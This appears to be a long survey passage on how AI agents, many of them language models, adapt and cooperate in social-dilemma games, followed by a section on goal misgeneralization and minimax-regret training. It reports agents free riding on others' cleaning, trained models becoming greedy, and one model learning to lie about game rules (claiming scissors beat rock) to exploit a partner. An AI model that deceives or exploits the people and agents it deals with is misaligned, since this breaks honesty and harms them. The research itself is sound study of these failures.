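In OpenCleanup, agents have to discover how to clean. Waste comes in five colors and three shades, and stations on the map supply four kinds of tool. The last two tools an agent has picked up, in order, determine what its cleaning beam does. Of the 16 possible pairs, seven have an effect:

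- Five pairs each remove light waste of one color.
- One pair turns medium waste into light waste.
- One pair turns dark waste into medium waste.

Removing dark waste takes three different pairs, though several agents can divide the work. There are $16!/9!$, or 57,657,600, ways to assign the seven effects to pairs.

In OpenHarvest, apples have five possible colors and three stages of ripeness. The stage at which an agent eats an apple determines how many points the apple gives and how quickly it grows back. For each color, the three stages can be ranked in six ways by points and six ways by regrowth speed, so there are $6^{10}$, or 60,466,176, possible sets of rules. An eaten apple still grows back only if others remain nearby.

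The meaning of cooperation did not change, and the agents' instructions largely explained it. The instructions included the facts that cleaning the river helps everyone, that a patch eaten bare never recovers during a trial, and that only an agent's own apples or points count toward its score. The agents started with a description of the dilemma but had to discover how to clean and which apples to pick.

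Guo, Fang and colleagues tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams of five copies of the same model. Each model played three episodes of each game, and each episode had five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules. From one trial to the next, the agents kept a record of what they had learned about the rules and a short list of lessons they had written for themselves. They could not communicate or see one another's scores.

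The models' weights did not change, so any improvement came from this memory. No agent trained by reinforcement learning in Cleanup or Harvest took part. The researchers say that training agents to adapt to such hidden rules is an open challenge.

### Learning the rules and then free riding

To score adaptation, Guo, Fang and colleagues compared the average reward per agent from trial to trial and counted how many hidden rules each agent had found. They measured cooperation separately. In OpenCleanup, they calculated the effective number of cleaners,

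$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% of the work and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. In OpenHarvest, they recorded when an agent ate the last apple. In both games, they also measured how unequal the rewards were.

Almost every model did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first because it needed less time to test tools. Teams of Claude agents, the strongest in both games, ate their first apple after 157 steps in the first trial and after an average of 47 steps in later trials.

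The effective number of cleaners then fell for nearly every model. This may reflect free riding, or specialization in which some agents clean while others harvest. The total amount of cleaning helps distinguish the two. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning about as much as before and maintained their rewards, while GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

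In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the end of every trial. The Claude teams made their apples last longest, especially in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the other agents, all copies of the same model, would take the apples.

Knowing the rules did not explain which models did well in OpenHarvest. The table shows four of the eight models, and its last column is derived from the two before it.

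| Model | Point values known by the end | Points per agent per trial | Points per apple | Apples eaten per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

The Claude agents ate 18% more apples than the Gemma agents but earned 38% more points from each one. Most of the difference between their scores came from picking apples at the right stage rather than from having more apples to eat. These two factors are partly linked, because an agent that waits for an apple to ripen also leaves it in place to help other apples regrow.

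These results come from only three sets of rules per game, out of tens of millions. They still show that agents can adapt to unfamiliar rules without becoming more cooperative, and can even become less cooperative as they adapt.

### One Claude agent among four other models

Guo, Fang and colleagues also formed teams from five different models. In OpenCleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But the Claude agent earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

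In OpenHarvest, the Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, noting that restraint was "futile" because the others stripped the patches. The mixed team used up its apples as quickly as teams of the weaker models did, and the Claude agent's advantage disappeared.

The researchers interpret the first result as one cooperative agent sustaining a public good at a loss to itself. Their Schelling diagrams suggest that the agent may instead have gained by cooperating. For these diagrams, they instructed some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a single cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector did when nobody cooperated, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. In OpenHarvest, agents earned more by defecting, no matter how many others cooperated.

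A selfish agent might therefore also clean when the others do too little, and stop sparing apples when the others take them. The Claude agent did both. In OpenCleanup, it earned less in the mixed team than in an all-Claude team, but the researchers did not test what it would have earned with the same teammates if it had stopped cleaning.

### What a good score means

An agent can do well on either benchmark without cooperating, but in different ways.

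| Test | What is unfamiliar | Whose rewards count | How to score well without cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | the partners | the tested agents' | exploit strangers who don't retaliate |
| OpenSocialJax, one model | the map and hidden rules | all five players' | find tools sooner or pick more valuable apples |
| OpenSocialJax, five models | the map, hidden rules and partners | each player's separately | let others do the cleaning |

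Melting Pot's version of Coins illustrates the objection that a score can reward exploiting generous strangers. In four of its seven scenarios, the partner reciprocates, and an agent earns the most by taking only coins of its own color. In the other three, the partner always cooperates, always defects or may be either type, and an agent earns the most by taking every coin. To get the highest score across all seven, an agent would have to find out whether its partner retaliates and take the partner's coins if it doesn't.

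Taking advantage of generosity isn't always harmful. In the Cleanup scenario with four altruistic strangers, the strangers clean whatever happens and rarely eat. Agapiou and colleagues argue that the tested agents serve everyone best by eating the apples, because cleaning would waste their time. That argument doesn't apply to Coins, where taking the other player's coins lowers the pair's total reward.

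Trivedi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting everyone's welfare. But the public scenarios included one that placed an agent among unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent can cooperate with them, but it scores higher if it defects.

When all five players in OpenSocialJax are copies of one model, the average includes everyone's reward, so an agent can't raise it just by taking apples from another. A high average means the group did well, though the reason may be skill rather than cooperation. In the mixed teams, each model has its own score, so a model can raise its score by taking apples from the others.

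Reporting the strangers' rewards alongside the tested agents' would reveal most exploitation. In Coins, for example, an agent that takes a cooperator's coins would score high while its partner scored very low. Both benchmarks already record these rewards. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues proposed the strangers' average reward as a secondary measure in 2021, but the contest two years later did not use it to rank entries.

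## Language models trained to cooperate in games

An agent trained from scratch in Cleanup learns about cooperation only from that game. A language model has learned about fairness, free riders and the Prisoner's Dilemma from text before it is trained on any game. It can also process the written rules of an unfamiliar game and answer in words, so researchers can move it between games with different actions without redesigning it. These advantages have only partly helped transfer. Models trained in one game have cooperated in others, but some had learned to favor a particular action label, and some kept cooperating when cooperation left everyone worse off.

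### Ordinary training and Advantage Alignment

Knowing what cooperation means doesn't stop a model from unlearning it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. The instructions called the moves A and B and never named the game.
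- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see these values. They state how many of each item they want, and if they ask for too many, the game divides the items in proportion to their demands.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the winning hand gives the higher value, so the players have to exchange messages to find out who has it.

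In the two splitting games, cooperating means leaving an item to the player who values it more. The roles change from round to round, so both players gain over time.

The researchers first used a multi-agent version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard way to train language models. It runs several copies of a game with the same values and hands, then compares an agent's reward in each copy with its average in the others. Training reinforces actions for which this difference, called the advantage, is positive, and each agent learns only from its own advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model initially earned more than greedy players would, but by the end of training the models had become greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then demanded all the coins.

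Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the partner. It reinforces an action at step $t$ in proportion to

$$A_t^{\text{own}} + \beta\gamma\,A_t^{\text{partner}}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^{\text{own}},$$

where $A^{\text{own}}$ and $A^{\text{partner}}$ are the two players' advantages, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has done well in recent rounds, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent therefore tends to learn reciprocity. It needs the partner's rewards during training but not afterward.

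Piche and colleagues also had the agent play about half its training games against earlier versions of itself. Without these older partners, agents in Split No-Comm became greedy despite the extra term. Agents trained with older partners but without the extra term ($\beta = 0$) became greedy in every game.

### Who exploits whom

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds per game. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and one run was unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives average points per round over all eight runs, with the first-named player's points first.

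| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and unconditional cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

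Greedy agents exploited unconditional cooperators heavily but gained little from Advantage Alignment agents. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat, as agents that shape their opponents' learning often do. When two cooperators played Trust-and-Split, each earned 49.9 points per round. When a greedy agent played a cooperator, the greedy agent earned less than one point more, while the cooperator earned 32 points less. Ordinary training produced greedy agents even though they gained so little by exploiting cooperators.

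In a harder test, the researchers froze one model and trained another to earn as much as possible against it. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the Qwen model could not gain by cheating and learned to cooperate, so the agent's policy carried over to a new partner in a familiar game.

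Piche and colleagues trained separate models for each game and chose a different $\beta$ each time (0.5, 1 and 2), so their results show that the method transfers across games with retuning. They did not test whether a model trained in one game cooperates in another. An obvious next test would be to place the Split No-Comm agents in Trust-and-Split, which uses the same rule for dividing items. The only transfer they tried was to train a different language model, Olmo3 7B, with the settings that had worked for Qwen in Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed answers.

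### Moral rewards in five matrix games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, moved a trained model between games. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma2-2b, a very small language model, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. At each step, the model received the payoff table and both players' last moves, then answered "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). In the main experiments, its partner played tit-for-tat.

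The researchers used reinforcement learning with several rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own points, and the utilitarian reward was the two players' total points. The deontological reward, named for the branch of ethics that judges acts by rules, was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. All the models received the same instruction to aim for the highest score, so the moral rewards had to override it.

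Tennant and colleagues then froze the models and tested them in four other games against a partner that moved at random, with the moves newly labelled "action3" and "action4". In the table, the first three payoff columns come from the paper. The last two give the two players' expected combined payoff if the random partner chooses each move half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defector / cooperator | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
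|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4 / 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 3 / 0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4 / 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 4 |

The deontological rule generalized well. In all five games, models trained on it almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and they mostly defected after a partner's defection. This is policy transfer to new payoffs, with cooperation still depending on the partner's last move.

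The utilitarian models overgeneralized, cooperating almost all the time regardless of what the partner had done or what the payoffs were. Against a random partner, cooperating gives the highest total payoff in three of the games and makes no difference to the total in Bach or Stravinsky. Only Defective Coordination can show whether a model still maximizes the total, because there the action in the "cooperate" position is worse for both players. The utilitarian models chose it anyway. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training only in the Prisoner's Dilemma had biased the models toward cooperating regardless of their moral goal.

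Although the two results look different, both kinds of model may have ignored the payoffs. Only the utilitarian reward revealed this, because the deontological rule depends only on the partner's last move, so a model can follow it perfectly without using the payoff table. In Defective Coordination, following the rule also lowers the total payoff whenever the random partner has just "cooperated".

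### Labels and positions

Further tests by Tennant and colleagues show how much the models relied on the form of the question. When they kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models kept choosing the labels they had learned, so the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, even with new labels, because the selfish models kept choosing the action in the same part of the table, which now meant cooperating.

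Replacing "action1" with "action3" is a weak test on its own because the new labels kept the old order, so a model could succeed by treating the lower number as cooperation. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for a set of prompts that described a game without payoffs. The trained models still tended to follow their usual patterns on those prompts.

The models performed better when the prompt gave the same payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt described an everyday choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to clean alone, their choices became closer to random, although the moral models still leaned toward cooperating. Results were similar when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma without giving the payoffs. The training therefore had some effect beyond its exact format, but the models did not fully apply the learned strategy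 when they had to rely on their knowledge of flatmates or game theory.

### Seed agents that persuade their teammates

A model can also affect cooperation by talking to other agents. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained "seed" agents to argue for cooperation, then placed them among unmodified models. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a trained policy transfers, but not about whether cooperation learned from rewards does.

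The main environment was the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the teammates speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both teams cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds multiply these points by 3, 5 and 10 respectively.

A larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote the training examples for Qwen3-14B. The examples were set in five stories, including one about a climate fund and one about a vaccine-sharing program. Hsing and colleagues kept examples containing arguments for collective welfare and removed those containing arguments for retaliation, so Qwen3-14B learned to keep cooperating even after the other team had exploited it.

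The researchers tested the seeds in three scenarios they had left out of training: a trade war, a dispute over computer chips and an abstract version with no story. The average cooperation rate was 24.8% without a seed, 62.2% with one and 95.6% with five. With five agents fine-tuned on general reasoning examples instead, the rate was only 31%, so the content of the cooperative examples mattered.

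Three seeds are a majority of five, so they can win the vote without persuading anyone else. The results with one or two seeds are better evidence of influence, and they varied between scenarios. In a separate set of five runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the chip scenario but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war.

To test whether arguments made the difference, Hsing and colleagues let seeds announce their votes but not explain them. With one seed, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. With three and four seeds, cooperation was only 50%, which is puzzling because the seeds could outvote their teammates. Either these seeds often voted to defect, or the figure averages a cooperating team with a defecting one. If it is an average, the drop with one seed may not be a fair comparison either.

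The seeds' cooperation also lowers their own team's score. Hsing and colleagues note that the opposing team always defected in their main experiments. Against such an opponent, a team loses 150 points over the game if it always cooperates and 75 if it always defects. Cooperating raises the total for both teams from −150 to 0, but the opponent gets all the gain. Persuasion can also spread defection. When the researchers trained a seed to argue for defecting and placed it among Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

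### From team votes to trading for survival

The strongest evidence of transfer between games comes from Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to stay alive. Half of them use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so they have to trade. After agreeing to a trade, each agent can keep its promise or cheat.

Hsing and colleagues compared a population of seeds, trained only on the Red-Black Game, with a population of unmodified models. The test environment had different rules, actions and number of players from the training game, and both populations received prompts telling them to put their own interests first. The seeds completed 91.5% of their attempted trades, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified models, and 85% of the seeds avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the unmodified models.

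Every agent in the successful population was a seed, so none had to deal with an unmodified exploiter. Honest trade also benefits both sides, so much of the improvement could come from agents getting better at reaching agreements rather than becoming more willing to make sacrifices.

Seeds had much less influence on others in Sugarscape than in team debates. The researchers mixed seeds with neutral, unmodified agents and measured how often two of the unmodified agents completed a trade with each other. The rate was 34.8% without seeds, 34.5% when seeds made up a fifth of the population and 38.2% when they made up half. These seeds also had altruistic prompts, so training alone doesn't explain their own good behavior. The effect was clearer in a public goods game, where players chose how much to contribute. The unmodified players' average contribution rose steadily from 58.5 with no seeds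 to 73.4 with four.

### Untuned agents in new scenarios

Models without special training in cooperation also struggle when the situation or the partner changes. The 2024 Concordia contest, the successor to the Melting Pot contest, tested this in text-based scenarios such as haggling, strikes and alliances between villages. All 25 teams used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and could change only the code around it, such as its memory and how it processed observations.

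On 14 held-out scenarios, the agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so they may have tailored their agents to those. The agents did worst when they had to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behavior. The model is small and old by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how poorly hand-tuned agents can generalize than of what language models can do now.

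In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the partners instead. They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. They instructed each model to maximize its own points. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Setting | Average payoff |
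|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Many rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new partner each round, whose past moves the model can see | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners too | 0.23 |

Cooperation sustained by repetition fell by about half when partners varied. The incentives don't explain this drop, because each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and Tewolde and colleagues show that this is enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation in all three repeated settings.

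The models handled reputation badly, and giving them more information made them worse at it. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. Baker's agents were also poor at judging a player by how it had treated others. A language model that learns to reciprocate with one steady partner, as Piche and colleagues' models did, may therefore not reciprocate in a population of strangers.

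### Recognizing the game or only its wording

A model might do well in these tests because it recognizes a game from its training text and recalls the usual advice. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in the training text. Piche and colleagues found that an untrained model could roughly follow an instruction to play tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that similar instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games. They hid the game's name, but this is only a partial safeguard because a model can recognize the payoff table.

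Transfer requires a model to recognize a social dilemma described in unfamiliar wording. This recognition goes wrong when the wording stays the same but the incentives change, as they did in Defective Coordination. The three held-out scenarios in the Red-Black Game instead change the wording and keep the payoffs and voting procedure. Success there shows that the trained models' cooperation did not depend on the training stories, but not that the models could recognize when cooperation had stopped being worthwhile.

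*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that two untuned models kept the same patterns of behavior when the researchers changed the size of the benefit, the cost of punishment and other settings in a public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B became more cooperative over time, while o1-mini became less cooperative. These patterns didn't depend on one familiar set of numbers, which seems to count against recognition. But a model whose choices depended little on the numbers would behave in the same way, so the stability doesn't show that either model understood the incentives.

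Experience in other games can even lower agents' payoffs in a new one. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), language-model agents played a curriculum of increasingly complex games, and their payoffs in a later public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%.

*Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned models with moral rewards in purely numerical games, which reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This result is the hardest to attribute to familiar wording, because the training contained no moral language. The effect appeared only when models trained on repeated public goods games whose complexity suited their ability. Training in two-player games of reciprocity, the kind Tennant and colleagues used, did not have this effect. Avoiding harmful actions is also easier than giving up some payoff to cooperate, since a model can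 often avoid harm by doing less.

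## Failed transfer as goal misgeneralization

An agent that cooperated in training but does badly in a new game may be unable to play it, or may play skillfully toward a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization. They have demonstrated it mostly in agents acting alone, and once in an agent that followed a misleading partner. Experiments on social dilemmas rarely measure enough to distinguish goal misgeneralization from other failures.

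### Skilled play toward the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

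By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

One test for goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities of the path an agent takes. The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals with weights $\eta(R)$. The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed rule $d$ without a goal. A low-scoring agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first probability is higher on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behavior for an agent that walked to the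 goal's old location, and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The agent counts as capable if it would need only a little further training to perform well, compared with learning from scratch. The paper defines a goal as any task that the agent's behavior performs well, so the agent doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

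Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. Training on many layouts of HarvestPatch could meet both conditions. The proxy "leave the last apple" protects a patch on all 10,000 layouts because they share the same regrowth rule. Adding more layouts can therefore make an agent more skilled without ever showing it a case where following the proxy fails to preserve the group's food supply.

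### Following a partner into losses

The case with a social partner began with an agent that learned to imitate. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained the agent to visit colored spheres in a repeating order that it had to discover. It gained 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and lost 1 for entering a wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

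In training, an expert bot that knew the order of visits often accompanied the agent and sometimes left partway through the episode. The agent earned reward only for its own visits, but following the bot was an easy way to learn the order. With its weights frozen, the agent could copy an expert in unfamiliar worlds and repeat the route after the expert had left. Either direction around the cycle earned the same reward, but in 1,000 trials every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

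Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy, though it could have stood still and lost nothing. Its observations included its recent reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

The agent still found its way around obstacles, so its skills were intact. When the researchers instead flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was simply incompetence, and it lost the agent much less reward.

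Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen the agent repeat a wrong route after the bot that demonstrated it had left. They attribute this to the agent having trained only with near-perfect experts. Yet the agent could follow experts whose movements were 50% noise, although it had never met those in training either. Its ability to follow noisy experts therefore did not stop it from copying a misleading one. The researchers suggest training with noisy experts and with experts that have other objectives, so that the agent learns whom to follow.

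This was not a social dilemma, because the bot gained nothing from having a follower and the agent gave up nothing to help it. But agents that learn to reciprocate also take cues from their partners. In Baker's experiments, an agent unsure of its own interests benefited from copying a better-informed partner. If an agent's training partners are all reliable guides, copying them can work as well as pursuing the intended goal.

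### Four explanations and a test

Suppose an agent learned in HarvestPatch to leave the last apple in each patch, and a frozen copy then appears to stop cooperating in a new game. There are four possible explanations:

- **It lacks the skill.** It can't find its way around, or can't work out how the new game functions.
- **It pursues a stand-in.** It learned to leave last apples, whether or not that helps anyone.
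- **It only ever sought its own reward.** It spared apples in training because other players punished overharvesting, or because it came back later to eat what had regrown.
- **Cooperation now calls for different conduct.** The agent still acts for the group, but the experimenter is counting the acts that mattered in the old game.

A hypothetical variant of Harvest shows how to tell these apart. As in HarvestPatch, taking the last fresh apple destroys the patch. In the variant, an apple also spoils if nobody picks it for a long time, and the rot kills the patch unless somebody removes the spoiled apple. Removing it uses the ordinary picking action, earns no reward and lets a fresh apple grow in its place. The game is still a dilemma, because each player would rather eat fresh apples and leave the spoiled ones to others.

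The experimenter watches the agent just before it leaves a patch for good. Other players will keep harvesting there, and the agent has already seen rot destroy several patches.

| Explanation | If the last apple is fresh | If the last apple has spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the skill | no consistent choice | no consistent choice |
| It pursues "leave the last apple" | leaves it | leaves it |
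| It seeks only its own reward | takes it | leaves it |
| It acts for the group in a new way | leaves it | removes it |

Scoring agents by the number of last apples they leave in place would rank the agent with the stand-in goal first, above the only agent that saves the patch.

An agent may fail to cooperate in a new environment because it lacks skill or because it learned the wrong goal, and these failures need different remedies. More practice may help an agent that lacks skill. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a better model of the world may only make an agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

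The test needs controls because a frozen agent can respond to the new rule only if it has memory and has learned to adapt during play. Otherwise, it might leave the spoiled apple out of ignorance, even if it had learned to serve the group. Following Shah and colleagues' criterion, the experimenter could briefly train a copy with a reward for removing spoiled apples and see whether it learns much faster than an untrained agent. This would test the agent's capability but wouldn't reveal which goal it was pursuing before the extra training.

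The agent might also have learned a different stand-in, such as avoiding any apple that stands alone. Langosco and colleagues faced a similar question in CoinRun, where an agent could have learned either to move right or to reach the wall at the end. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" was the better description. In the Harvest variant, the experimenter could run a similar test by placing a single apple outside any patch, where picking it harms nobody.

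Appearance is another complication, because the agent may not treat a spoiled apple as an apple. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color. They trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

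Brown and Young also found that goals learned in one stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. An agent trained in Harvest and then in Cleanup might therefore keep leaving the last apples in a patch, although this is pointless in Cleanup. Their agents were alone in mazes, though, so the finding may not apply to agents that share an environment.

Overharvesting doesn't prove that an agent is selfish either. Shah and colleagues placed a single agent, with no others to exploit, in a grid world where it earned 1 point for each tree it chopped. The chance that a new tree would appear at each step was about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one and one in a million with none. As the agent became better at chopping, it usually wiped out the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before learning restraint. Before the trees ran out, faster chopping had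 always earned more points, so the agent had no experience that distinguished "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible".

### Goals that were never in the reward

The third explanation, that the agent only sought its own reward, usually isn't goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish what designers want, the objective they train on, and the objective that best describes the agent's behavior. Goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the last two. If an agent trained on its own reward spares apples only while others can fine it, then strips the patches where nobody can, it is still doing what its training rewarded. Its designers may have hoped it would care about the group, but the reward didn't include that.

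The term "goal misgeneralization" fits better when the training reward includes other players' outcomes, as prosocial rewards do. The closest example may be Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian language models, which kept "cooperating" in a game where that lowered the total payoff. But the models may not have been able to use the payoff table properly, and briefly retraining them in that game would help show whether they could.

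The formal definition is also hard to apply to groups. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into their division between goal-directed agents and rules without goals. One difficulty is that what an agent does depends on its partners. In a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, a patient selfish agent and an altruist may both cooperate in every round, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from that pairing. An unconditional cooperator is a more informative partner, because a selfish agent that adapts will exploit it and an altruist won't.

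A group can also appear to have a goal that none of its members pursues. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, a group of selfish agents appeared to aim for sustainable harvesting, but the apples lasted only because the agents removed one another from the game.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Designers can reduce goal misgeneralization by training agents in situations where pursuing the stand-in goal would not achieve the intended one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But designers may not know in advance which situations to include.

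Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to find them automatically. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable reward and what the policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those.

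Suppose a mouse earns up to 1 point for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that learns only to go to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may never correct it. In the other 1% of mazes, its regret can be close to 1, so an adversary that picks mazes to maximize regret will choose those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

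Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far training may stop short of its optimum. If the share of revealing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that follows the stand-in can count as nearly optimal under ordinary training. By contrast, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward on any mix of the available levels. This guarantee holds when the agent can observe the whole level and is slightly weaker otherwise.

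The researchers then trained agents in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, agents collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good stand-in for opening chests. With ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to be revealing to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and key games, compared with about 1% in the dish game.

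In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the original levels were revealing, and some needed fewer. The strongest version generalized well in all three games even when only 0.001% were revealing. It could edit promising levels to make similar ones, and it had access to the highest achievable reward on each level.

Designers usually don't know the maximum possible reward. When the same method used the highest reward seen so far as an estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Agents rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and understated the regret.

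The adversary also needs access to levels that reveal the misgeneralized goal. If the original mix had none, the method worked only when the adversary's edits could create them. In HarvestPatch, an adversary that only rearranged patches could never expose the goal "leave the last apple". It would have to change the rules, for example by making apples spoil.

### Regret when other players matter

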